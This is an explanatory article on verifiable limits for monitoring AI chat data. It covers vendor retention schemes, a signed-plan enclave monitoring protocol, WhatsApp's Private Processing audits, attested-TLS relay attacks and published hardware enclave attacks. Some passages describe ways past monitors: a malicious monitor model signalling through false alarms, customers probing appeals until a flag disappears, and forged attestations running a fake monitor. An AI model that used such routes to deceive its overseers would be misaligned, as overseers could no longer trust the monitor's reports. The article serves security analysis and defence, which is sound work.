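Under both systems, "zero retention" has a looser meaning than before, when no stored copy had to exist anywhere. The Stack observes that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, although in their own cloud accounts and under their own retention policies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for EFS have ZDR on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all traffic to the affected models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and it plans to let customers supply their own storage and keys.

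### What a customer can check

The customer is both the party being monitored and the one verifying the limits on what the monitor can see. It can check a good deal about where its data are, but very little about what happens to the data after a monitor reads them.

| Limit | What the customer can check | What rests on the company's word or a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations stay in the customer's account | Its own files, permissions and settings | That the model's servers keep no copy |
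| The monitor reads only what it should | Storage access logs and key logs | What it looks for in each file |
| Nobody at the company reads the content | With retained data at Anthropic, a feed of staff views | That every view reaches the feed, and that staff cannot use the monitor's access |
| Alerts contain no content | The alerts that the customer receives | What else the monitor sends to the company |
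| The company does not train on the data | Nothing | The whole limit |

Cloud storage services can log each request for a file, typically recording the time, the account that made the request, the file's name and whether the service allowed it. If the bank stores its chats in daily files, it can use the log to see when the monitor's account reads Tuesday's file. If the same account fetches that file forty times or starts opening files from last year, the bank can notice and withdraw the account's permission.

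The log entry records nothing that happens after the storage service hands over the file. It would be the same whether the monitor searched the chats for hacking and deleted its copy, searched them for planned mergers, saved them to another disk or displayed them on an employee's screen. Withdrawing the monitor's permission afterwards stops further reads but does not delete a copy it already has.

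Customer-managed encryption keys give customers another way to restrict and audit access to their data. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes the general mechanism for data that the company stores. A data key encrypts the content, and the customer's own key, held in its cloud provider's key service, encrypts (or "wraps") the data key. Anthropic's software must use the key service to unwrap the data key before it can read the content. Anthropic says every such operation appears in the cloud provider's audit log, so the customer does not depend on a log that Anthropic writes. The customer can also revoke access to the key. Data stored before the customer turned the feature on stays under Anthropic's keys.

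But the key log records only the unwrapping. Like the storage log, it doesn't record what the software then does with the text. The key service also checks less than the one in Google's Recorder system, which releases a key to a program only if the program's measurement is on the approved list. Here the customer grants access to an Anthropic account, and the key service cannot check which program is running under that account.

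The automated system must read a customer's content in plain text to classify it. Unless that system runs in an enclave, its administrators can usually read the content too. This weakens the inference in OpenAI's announcement that its staff cannot access the content because they have no copy of the customer's keys.

Anthropic provides more evidence about staff access to the conversations it stores under the 30-day rule. Eligible customers can request a feature that records each employee view in the customer's own activity feed. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* says that a beta version also commits these entries to a signed, append-only log, which customers can verify independently of the systems that serve Claude. Customers could then detect whether Anthropic had later altered or removed an entry. They could not detect a view that was never recorded, so they still have to trust Anthropic's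 statement that reviewers cannot bypass the log.

On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the EFS safeguards, and the data stay within its environment. AWS says it does not share retained conversations with the companies that make the models. A bank that already keeps its records with AWS therefore does not have to trust another company with its chats, but it does have to accept that AWS both runs the monitor and writes the log of what the monitor reads.

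Remote attestation could provide some of the missing evidence, but neither company mentions it or an enclave in its announcement or its public pages on data retention. Both companies have produced technical white papers. Anthropic linked to its paper in June, and wrote it before announcing EFS. It covers the threat model and privacy controls for the 30-day rule. OpenAI promised its paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to that paper for details of Private Retention. Even a thorough description of the controls would not let the bank check which program is reading its chats. Gogia expected this problem in August, when he said that the architecture was entirely feasible but verification would be difficult.

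## Monitoring plans signed by both sides and run in an enclave

A bank that uses either company's safeguards can see that a monitor opened its chats, but not what the monitor looked for. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that the AI company and its customer both sign a *plan* that fixes the scope of the monitoring in advance. An open-weight language model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, then carries out the plan inside an attested enclave. Both sides must sign again to change the scope. This arrangement is called *Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring*, and an open-source prototype called *auditor in a box* runs it from end to end.

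### A language model as the neutral party

Two firms that distrust each other can hire an accountant to read both sets of books and report only what they agreed to share. Multi-party computation lets them do this without the accountant, but they have to express their question as an exact mathematical function, and nobody knows how to do that for "is this user seeking help with a break-in?"

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a language model instead of an accountant to check private information. In its simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, a limit on the inputs (two whole numbers) and a limit on the output (the word "first" or "second"). A regulator could use the same method to check that a business doesn't store passwords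 unencrypted. The model would read the company's code and could answer only yes or no.

Shumailov and colleagues want a model that is good enough at the task and retains nothing between uses, so that one party's data cannot turn up in a later answer. They also want every route into and out of the system to be fixed and verifiable. They describe the resulting guarantees as "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography. They think this is partly unavoidable, because a question in ordinary language has no exact definition against which to prove an answer correct.

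The bank can examine the model only if it is open. Before signing, the bank can run the same model and prompt on its own test chats and count the mistakes. But a determined party can mislead a language model, and both sides have unlimited time to study an open one beforehand. As a defence, the prototype's developers suggest either naming several models in the plan and having the enclave pick one at random for each run, or letting each side add a filter that the other cannot inspect. A secret filter is unaudited code, so it would need read-only access and a tight limit on what it could send out.

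### From signed plan to released answer

For the bank's chats, the protocol would work as follows:

1. The bank and the AI company sign a plan. It lists the permitted categories of question, the format of the answers and, for statistics, the smallest group that the enclave may report on.
2. The enclave generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. It saves the private key only in a form that the same program on the same chip can recover.
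3. The AI company encrypts each chat with the public key as the chat happens, and stores only the encrypted version.
4. To search the chats, the company sends the enclave the signed plan, the encrypted chats and its questions.
5. The enclave decrypts the chats, checks each question against the plan, runs the ones that conform and releases only the agreed answers.

The measurement taken at launch doesn't cover prompts loaded later, so the measured program rejects any plan that lacks the bank's signature. The bank may also want evidence afterwards of which plan produced a particular verdict. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes one way to provide it, where the enclave signs a record for each answer that links hashes of the model, prompt, input and output.

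The company can search weeks of chats together, whereas the older filters for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, as OpenAI acknowledged in August. The ICML paper says this reconciles monitoring with zero data retention. The prototype's developers are more careful and call it "ZDR-lite", because the logs still exist in encrypted form. It therefore doesn't help a bank whose rules forbid any stored copy, but it gives a bank that mainly objects to strangers reading its chats much stronger evidence than a storage log can.

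Because the company encrypts the chats, a hostile customer also cannot edit them before the monitor reads them. But the protocol does not cover the servers that run the assistant, so the fourth of the five claims, that no other path to the data exists, still depends on a promise unless the assistant runs in an enclave too. Software updates are also awkward because a new version of the search program has a different measurement and can't recover the old key. The company must either keep the old version running until its logs expire or build an audited way to transfer the key.

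Requiring the second signature makes monitoring less effective at catching attacks. When a new kind of attack appears, the AI company cannot search the bank's chats for it until the bank agrees. A front company set up by attackers could refuse to sign, although the AI company could then stop serving it. The attackers would also know what the monitor was looking for, because they would have read the plan.

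### Alice's twenty chats

The prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine from Tinfoil, and its developers publish the exact software image so that outsiders can compare it with the enclave's measurement. A plan is an ordered list of steps. Some steps are code, and both parties sign its exact text. The others call a named open model, each with a written policy that the model must apply.

In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of chats, and a fictional lab may ask only what share is about work and what share is personal. Suppose Alice uploads 20 chats. A model first checks the lab's prompt against the policy, and nothing else runs unless the prompt passes. A model then labels the chats and finds 14 about work and 6 personal. Next, code scans the result for identifying details and confirms that each group has at least three members. After a last policy check, the lab receives the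 two counts, which give a split of 70% to 30%, but never the text of the chats.

If Alice had only 2 personal chats, that group would be too small to report. The code would also have to withhold the other group's count of 18, because a lab that knows the batch size could find the 2 by subtraction.

A minimum group size protects less than it may seem to. All 20 chats are Alice's, so the lab learns how she divides her time. Comparing results can also expose a single chat. If Alice adds one chat the next day and the lab asks again, the counts might change from 14 and 6 to 14 and 7. Both groups exceed the minimum of three on both days, but the lab now knows that the new chat was personal. To guard against such comparisons, Google's Recorder analysis adds random noise and limits how often an analysis can use each upload. A plan that relies on a minimum group size has to specify which batches the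 lab may ask about and how often.

### What one bit a week allows

The prototype's developers also envision using it for outside audits. An evaluator would spend time inside an AI lab, work out which questions matter and turn one into a program for the enclave. The question might be whether the lab trains its models on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The program would run regularly and release one bit a week.

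A year of weekly yes-or-no answers carries at most 52 bits, less than seven characters of ordinary text. This limit holds even if the model is malicious or the prompt is badly written, because a short piece of ordinary code discards everything except the yes or no before the output leaves the enclave. The lab can verify the limit by reading that code and checking that the attested program contains it.

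How reassuring 52 bits a year is depends on the size of the secret:

| Secret | Approximate size | Time to leak at one bit a week |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each | 128 billion bits | 2.5 billion years |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | Nearly 5 years |
| A 16-digit card number whose last digit is a checksum | 50 bits | 50 weeks |

The cap is overwhelming protection for model weights, and for a card number it is merely slow.

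The count must also include every way the result can vary. If the enclave can return "yes", "no" or nothing, each week has three possible outcomes and the yearly limit rises to 82 bits. The timing of an answer can also carry information. The Trusted Model Environment system has its model always generate a fixed number of tokens, because a longer answer would otherwise take visibly longer. A plan could deal with both problems by fixing the release time and treating a failed run as a "yes". Ten programs restricted in this way could together release 520 bits a year.

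The cap limits the amount of information, but even one bit can be very sensitive. A trader would pay a great deal for a yes-or-no answer on whether the bank is preparing a takeover bid. Noise like Google's would blur that answer, but it would also hide the one customer a safety monitor is looking for. So the bank depends on the enclave blocking the takeover question.

A hard cap also makes it easier to consider using a closed model, which attackers would find harder to study. Such a model could still misuse its one bit by raising a false alarm to signal something else it had read. If five models from five companies were used and only their majority verdict was released, at least three would have to collude to do this.

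### Rules in code and rules left to a model

According to the ICML paper's summary, out-of-scope questions "are never evaluated". In the prototype, a language model classifies which questions are out of scope, so this guarantee is weaker than the one about the number of bits.

| Rule in the plan | What applies it | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is one bit | Code | It holds in every run |
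| No group has fewer than three members | Code | It holds for each result, but not for comparisons between results |
| The result contains no identifying details | Code that searches for set patterns | It catches the patterns on the list and may miss others |
| The question is within scope | A language model with a written policy | It holds as often as the model judges correctly |

Suppose the policy allows questions about attempts to break into computer networks, and the AI company asks whether a chat discusses weaknesses in the bank's trading system. That could be a security question or a way to learn about the bank's business. Two lawyers might disagree, and the model's verdict comes with no proof. The bank could instead require its signature on the exact wording of every question. Ordinary code could then check that each submitted question exactly matches one on the signed list. But the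 AI company could no longer write new questions on its own as threats change, and a model would still have to decide which chats fit each question.

Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to check whether a network of points had been coloured so that no two linked points shared a colour. A few lines of code can do this without error. Across a thousand random networks, the model was right 35% of the time and recognized only 14% of the valid colourings. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more durable finding is that the model wrote correct code for the check more often than it gave a correct verdict itself. Where a rule is exact, a model can draft the code for it, and the two parties can read and sign the result.

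The Trusted Model Environment project built and tested a version of Shumailov's idea in which the models answer in free text. It used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and documents containing names and other details to be kept secret. When questions were designed to extract these details, between 57% and 100% of the answers in one task repeated some of them word for word. The details leaked through answers the enclave was supposed to release, so the enclave itself had not failed.

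The researchers then trained the models further to resist such questions and had a second model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. Word-for-word leaks fell to about 1%. Counting paraphrases, the rate was 1% to 3%, and it reached 5% for one model when the questions asked for the details indirectly. The paraphrase figures may be too low, because the same type of model filtered and graded the answers and could miss the same paraphrase both times. The filter took 8.6 seconds per answer, compared with two or three seconds to write the answer. Attestation added about 0.1% to the running time.

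The researchers call these "empirical guarantees", meaning that the safeguards held up against the attacks they tried. At a 3% leak rate, a thousand hostile questions would still yield about thirty leaks. A one-bit answer is too short to contain a name, regardless of what the model does.

### Appealing against a false flag

The monitor will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI's customers can appeal by sending the company the conversations, but this gives up the privacy the system was meant to protect. The prototype's developers want appeals to be heard inside the enclave. They reason that if a flag is false, some context would show this, and the flagged party has a strong incentive to provide it.

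Suppose the monitor flags a chat in which a bank engineer asks how to get into "Fort Knox", the bank's name for one of its own test servers. The bank has a fixed time to appeal. It can propose a minimal change to the data, such as replacing the nickname with "our test server", and have the enclave rerun the same question. Or it can propose a second question, such as whether the bank's equipment list includes a test server called Fort Knox. The enclave runs both kinds of appeal under prompts that both sides have signed, so the AI company can't use an appeal to widen its search.

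The developers believe this can resolve "basically any dispute", which seems too optimistic. The bank itself supplies the equipment list, and the enclave cannot verify that the list is genuine. Some evidence, such as a manager's spoken permission for a security test, is not in any file. Appeals correct only false alarms, because nobody will appeal when the monitor misses an attack.

A dishonest customer could also keep submitting small changes until the flag disappeared. To expose this, the developers propose a public append-only ledger for each plan that would record every appeal and whether it succeeded. The ledger would show an occasional quick correction for an honest customer and a series of rejections for someone searching for a way past the monitor.

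For a successful appeal, a model inside the enclave would add a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." That summary could undo the output limit. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 66 bits, more than a year of weekly yes-or-no answers. If the model had to choose from a fixed list of 16 reasons instead, the summary could carry only four bits.

Because mistakes can be appealed, the developers would make the monitor more sensitive, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. A large customer could then have many appeals to prepare. If the bank's staff have 10,000 chats a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, that means 100 appeals a day.

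### How far the prototype has come

Auditor in a box shows that two parties can write a plan, sign it and run it in a real enclave. It doesn't yet protect anyone's data, because visitors to the public demonstration can sign in as both parties and see what each has submitted. Restarting the enclave may also erase the plans and data, and a monitor for stored chats would need to keep them through restarts. The developers also report that no counterparty who really wanted to break the guarantees has tested the system.

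Writing a plan is difficult. The developers compare it to negotiating a contract, except that both sides also have to predict how a prompt will behave on chats that neither can show the other. Their demonstration includes a tool that estimates how many false alarms and missed cases a prompt would produce, but the quality of the sample chats limits the accuracy of the estimate.

A finished version would still depend on the enclave. Gloria Z considers the biggest problem to be that outsiders cannot audit the hardware, because chip design and manufacture are largely closed to them. Shumailov and colleagues pointed to a narrower problem. Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs had no built-in way to guarantee that nothing remained in memory after a run, so operators who wanted that assurance had to take measures such as switching the machine off and on again.

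In outside audits, the enclave can check only the data it receives, so a lab could connect the auditor's program to one training run and do something different in another. The developers would address this by sending the evaluator back regularly, with broad access to the lab's systems, to check that the program is still connected to the real work and to look for new questions. Between visits, the weekly bit covers only the systems the lab has left connected.

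## WhatsApp's Private Processing and what outside reviewers found

No determined attacker has tried to break auditor in a box yet, but outsiders have extensively tested a much larger system built from the same parts. *Private Processing* runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, says it cannot look into. Although it serves users rather than policing them, a monitor with provable limits would need the same kind of evidence, so the weaknesses that reviewers found matter for monitors too.

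WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers cannot read the messages they relay. This makes it hard to offer features such as summaries of unread messages, because the language models that write them are often too large for a phone. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised to run the models on servers without giving anyone outside the chat access to the messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a planned addition, Side Chat, which would let users privately ask Meta's AI about a conversation.

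### From the phone to the enclave

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, sets out the route of a request:

1. The phone gets an anonymous token from Meta. The token proves that a request comes from a real WhatsApp user, but Meta should not be able to match it to the person who received it.
2. The phone asks for a connection through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. The relay removes the phone's network address and cannot read the request.
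3. Meta's gateway checks the token and chooses an enclave by region and load.
4. The enclave generates a new key pair and returns a certificate containing an attestation signed by its AMD processor. The phone checks the attestation and confirms that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has logged the enclave's software.
5. The phone sends the messages over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, which keeps no copy after the session.

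The models run on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta concedes that when a model needs several GPUs, the links between them are unencrypted. To protect the data on those links, it relies partly on their speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

The relay and the tokens are meant to stop Meta from singling out a user. Suppose Meta ran 10,000 enclaves and an insider had secretly compromised one. If the gateway cannot tell users apart, someone who makes 50 requests has about a 0.5% chance of reaching the compromised enclave. A gateway that could recognize that person could send all 50 requests there. For some features, the phone uses the relay only until Meta has chosen an enclave, and then connects directly. Meta may then see the phone's address, so it relies on random selection, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of enclaves to choose from to prevent targeting.

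The bank's monitor could use part of this design. To flag an account, the enclave needs data identifying whose chats it is searching, but the software that assigns chats to enclaves doesn't need that data.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for Apple's devices, is similar. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a transparency log, and devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match it. When the service launched in 2024, it ran on servers with Apple-designed chips, so Apple was both the operator and the root of trust. At least those two roles are separate in Meta's system, because its users depend on AMD and Nvidia for the hardware.

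### What the auditors found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system in February 2025, before launch. Six consultants spent four weeks on it, with full access to the source code and the running machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly. It left eight open, all of low or informational severity. The consultants found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or that the system retained them afterwards.

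In each of the high-severity findings, the attestation could be valid and still leave open a question that a user or researcher needed answered.

| Problem | What a valid attestation did not establish | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded settings after the measurement | That no unapproved code was running | Fixed |
| The host supplied unmeasured hardware tables | That the host could not read the enclave's memory | Fixed |
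| The enclave did not check the GPU's attestation | That the GPU was genuine and in protected mode | Fixed |
| Attestations lacked a random number from the phone | That the attestation was recent | Fixed |
| The phone relied on the version number that the firmware reported | That the firmware had the latest security fixes | Fixed |
| The phone accepted log entries from outside the expected categories | That researchers could find every program in use | Fixed |
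| The phone accepted any genuine AMD chip | That the machine belonged to Meta | Partly fixed |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the software from source | That the program matched its source code | Partly fixed |

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) states that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That seems slightly overstated, given the last two rows of the table.

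Attestation keys extracted from some AMD chips are freely available online, and anyone who has one can sign a false attestation. Meta now logs the certificate of each chip it uses, so outsiders can check the log for chips whose keys are known to be stolen. They still cannot confirm that the listed chips are intact and in Meta's buildings. This gap matters more now that XCA's *Mior* (2026) has demonstrated a way to forge AMD attestations using software alone.

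Outsiders also cannot yet confirm what source code the enclave's software was built from. Meta gives eligible researchers the compiled programs and has moved to more open-source components, but without a reproducible build, researchers have to analyze the compiled programs. They would have to repeat this often, because Meta releases a new version of the enclave's base software about once a week. At that pace, it has issued nearly 80 versions since Trail of Bits last checked Meta's fixes in May 2025.

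Meta commissioned a second audit, covering the message summaries, from the consultancy NCC Group. NCC Group (2025) examined the prompts, the choice of models and the logs as well as the enclaves. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that the audit took 115 person-days and describes the verdict as favourable, with warnings about critical dependencies and remaining openings for attack. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings. Together with those from Trail of Bits, that makes 49, though some may overlap.

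Meta paid for both audits, which is normal for this kind of work. The limits on coverage are more important. Trail of Bits did not test physical tampering or review Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log monitor or the chip makers' firmware.

### Settings outside the measurement

The most instructive problem was *incomplete measurement*, where the measurement leaves out something that can change the program's behaviour. Two enclaves with the same measurement can then do different things.

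After the hardware had taken the measurement, Private Processing read a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs receive when they start. A Meta insider who could edit that file could have made the enclave load extra code, such as code to record every message, and the phone would still have received the approved measurement. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and restricts their values.

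The hardware tables tell an operating system which devices a machine has. Here, they came from the hypervisor, which the enclave is supposed to keep out. Someone who controlled the hypervisor could have used false tables to gain access to the enclave's memory. Meta extended the measurement to include a hash of the expected tables, and the enclave's bootloader now compares the tables it receives with that hash.

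One remedy, checking a setting for dangerous values, lets Meta change the setting freely, but whoever writes the check has to anticipate every dangerous value. The other, adding the setting to the measurement, catches any change, including harmless ones, so each change needs a new approved hash.

The prompt is a monitor's most important setting, and Google leaves it out of its log for Recorder. Meta logs a hash of each system prompt and each model and includes proof of the logging in its attestations, but it keeps the contents private. An outsider can therefore tell that a prompt has changed, but can't tell whether the new one is for summarizing a chat or listing the political opinions in it.

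This is a smaller problem for WhatsApp's users than it would be for the bank. WhatsApp's answer goes back to the user, and Meta says it designed the system so that the company cannot infer the output of any classifier inside, even from the amount of traffic. A monitor's answers go to the AI company, so the bank would need to read the prompt itself, or at least have an auditor read it and confirm its hash.

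### Recognizing one user

Three of the four medium-severity flaws weakened the anonymous routing. Phones used to fetch the encryption keys for the relay and the tokens from Meta's servers. Meta could have given one person a unique key, which would have marked their requests even though the relay hid their address. A flaw in how Meta issued tokens could have made people identifiable in a similar way.

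Phones now fetch the keys from Fastly, which is supposed to give everyone the same ones. Phones also require a mathematical proof that Meta issued each token correctly. But users must still trust Fastly and Meta not to combine their records, because the design does not try to prevent collusion between them.

Hess and colleagues point out that an insider with access to several internal logs could still narrow down who sent a request by comparing regions and times, because each of Meta's roughly 100 network locations serves a region. Meta replied that this would be difficult once the service had a lot of traffic, and that it planned to make the timing of tokens less revealing. The auditors rated the finding informational, and Meta left it open.

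### A genuine enclave and the wrong machine

In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a German university, reported a problem with the link between an attestation and the connection that delivers it. Trail of Bits had missed this problem.

Web connections use a protocol called TLS. It begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on secret keys, and then encrypts everything that follows. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation, in many products during the handshake. The phone needs to know that it is connected to the enclave described in the attestation, but the attestation alone shows only that such an enclave produced it. If the attestation isn't firmly tied to the connection, the phone can verify a genuine enclave and then send the messages to another machine.

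The phone's random number does not solve this, because it proves only that the attestation is recent. A genuine enclave can produce a recent attestation while a different machine holds the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the general point that a valid identity and a valid attestation are insufficient "if they authenticate different endpoints".

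In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) examine seven ways of binding an attestation to a connection during the handshake. These use random numbers from the client, the server's public key, a value derived from the handshake, or some combination. The researchers modelled each one in ProVerif, which searches descriptions of protocols for possible attacks. None of the seven prevented *relay attacks*, in which a client accepts evidence from a machine other than the one it is connected to. In earlier work, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the group found related *diversion attacks*, which redirect a connection to a compromised machine, in an Intel protocol and a draft internet standard.

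How much access an attacker needs for a relay attack depends on what the attestation covers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that if it covers the server's public key, the attack works only if the matching private key or the chip's attestation key has leaked. An attestation that covers only a random number lacks this protection.

The published accounts disagree about what WhatsApp's attestation covers. Sardar and colleagues list it as covering only the random number. Meta's October white paper describes it as covering both the number and the public key, and Hess and colleagues had already found the public key there in 2025. If the white paper is right, an attacker would have to extract a private key from the enclave quickly, because the enclave creates a new one for each connection. That attack is much harder, but the binding still gives no protection once the attacker has the key.

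The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-33697, covers only Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected. Other products use similar designs:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Issued an advisory in March 2026 and plans a stronger binding |
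| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Issued an advisory in July 2026 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's sample implementation | The project declared it vulnerable and archived the code in July 2026 |
| Privasys's versions of two TLS libraries | Acknowledged the flaw in July 2026 |
| Meta's Private Processing | Acknowledged the results, according to Sardar; the October white paper still places attestation inside the handshake |

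In *TLS and TEEs*, their reply for Cocos AI, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding. They stress that an attacker would have to both break the enclave's memory protection and intercept the network connection, but they concede that their protocol depended entirely on one private key staying inside the enclave. OpenCVE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), offers ways to reduce the risk but "no complete workaround".

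Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in one way of binding attestation to a connection and doesn't affect the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the distinction is sound. He recommends completing attestation before handing over any secrets. The bank's key service works this way, so a machine that only relays the exchange cannot decrypt the chats. This arrangement also fails if the enclave's private key leaks.

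*TEE Anchor* proposes adding proof that the machine belongs to an organization whose buildings keep attackers out. That could help a bank that rents machines from a cloud firm it trusts, but WhatsApp's users would be relying on Meta to protect the machines from Meta itself. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg objects more broadly that the foundations of confidential cloud computing are "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. dkg would keep AI on the user's own device. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also consider on-device AI less concerning than AI on a company's servers.

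The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a remedy. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn in July 2026. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), published in revised form the same month, proposes attesting after the handshake, when the two ends already share secret keys and can tie the evidence to them. Trail of Bits had recommended an earlier version in April. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) adds a way to carry the messages without changing TLS itself. Both proposals are still drafts.

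Attesting later creates a new problem, because the connection opens before the check is complete. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* working group, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent an app from using the connection before attestation succeeds. The WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, would have to hold back messages until then.

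## Published attacks on enclaves, 2018 to 2026

WhatsApp's phone app, Google's key service and the bank's search all depend on the first of the five claims, that the hardware is genuine and sound. Many of the problems in WhatsApp's system were in the software around the enclave, such as settings the measurement didn't cover or an attestation that was only weakly bound to its connection. Better engineering can fix those problems. Since 2018, researchers have also broken processors, their firmware and the encryption of their memory, and some of these flaws can't be fixed in existing machines.

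### Leaked data and forged attestations

Some attacks expose the contents of one enclave. The bank's operator might, for example, read the chats that one machine was searching at the time. This would be a serious breach, but chats on other machines would stay private, and the attestation would still be true because the agreed program was running.

Forged attestations do more damage because they defeat the verifier as well. If the AI company obtains one chip's attestation key, it can sign a report that contains the approved measurement and the bank's latest random number. The report passes every check, so the key service releases the key that decrypts the chats to a program that may be running on an ordinary server with no enclave. The source audit and the output limit then don't protect the chats, because a different program is reading them.

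That program can also report false results. The Hacker News, a security news site, quotes researchers who said their attack let them return incorrect output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process". A company that wanted to hide misuse could run a fake monitor that reports every chat as harmless.

Some attackers can make genuine hardware sign a false measurement without stealing a key. They need that same machine for each false report, whereas a stolen key works on any computer until verifiers stop accepting it.

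A leak from one enclave can also spread if many machines share a secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a private key from one node of Secret, a blockchain network that runs on enclaves, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. In a system like Google's Recorder analysis, a leak from the key service could expose every upload whose key the service still held.

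In the table, "host control" means administrator-level control of a server's software, including the hypervisor. The operator of a monitor always has this.

| Attack | Products | Access needed | Reported cost | Guarantee lost | Response and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Intel SGX | Software on the machine | Software only | Secrecy of memory and of attestation keys | Intel issued updates and new keys |
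| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | Software only | Secrecy and integrity of memory; attestation | AMD acknowledged it and issued updates |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Host control, including stored firmware | Software only | Attestation, for any firmware version | AMD saw no need for action |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical access and host control | $50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory; AMD attestation | Out of scope; no fix for existing chips |
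| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access and host control | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope; no fix for existing chips |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; Nvidia GPUs indirectly | Physical access and host control | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; secrets in AMD virtual machines | Out of scope; no fix for existing chips |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and host control | $159 in parts | Integrity of memory; on TDX, also secrecy and attestation | Intel and AMD had advance notice; an optional TDX mode blocks part of it |

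### Attacks by software alone

Foreshadow showed that other software on a machine could read the memory of an Intel SGX enclave. It exploited a flaw in how processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may not need. The researchers used the flaw to extract attestation keys. Intel corrected it in microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, and gave updated machines new keys so that verifiers could reject the old ones.

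Many later attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP have led to similar repairs. For example, Google researchers found a way to load malicious microcode, and AMD issued an update that customers can confirm from the attestation report. In January 2026 The Hacker News reported StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls the host run code inside confidential virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, write that AMD has responded to such flaws with updates that raise the version number in the attestation.

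Updates don't always fix the underlying weakness. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which exploits the network that carries data between the parts of an AMD processor. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* that the attack gives a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory and lets it forge attestations. Five months later XCA announced Mior, which corrupts the same network in a different way, with much the same effect.

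Side-channel attacks mostly leak data, and chip makers often leave part of the defence to others. CounterSEVeillance, published in 2024, inferred secrets from the counters an AMD processor keeps of its own activity. Shen and Qin report that AMD has since added protection for these counters to newer chips. PowerHooK used power readings to recover parts of encryption keys. AMD called the attack another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and pointed to a supported configuration of SEV-SNP. SKYFALL, from 2026, extracts data from AMD's confidential virtual machines partly through gaps in earlier fixes.

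Hornetz and colleagues inferred prompts to a language model, and Intel responded that software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks if its developers follow Intel's guidelines. The bank's auditors therefore have to check whether the search program's pattern of memory use reveals anything about the chats, as well as confirm that the program sends out only a yes or a no.

The most damaging software finding concerns the secret from which AMD derives its attestation keys. On AMD's earlier enclaves, a chip always signed with the same key. An attacker who got the key through old, flawed firmware could sign reports that claimed the newest version. SEV-SNP was meant to prevent this by tying the key to the firmware version. In simplified form, each chip holds a secret seed, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

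s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on down to s₀

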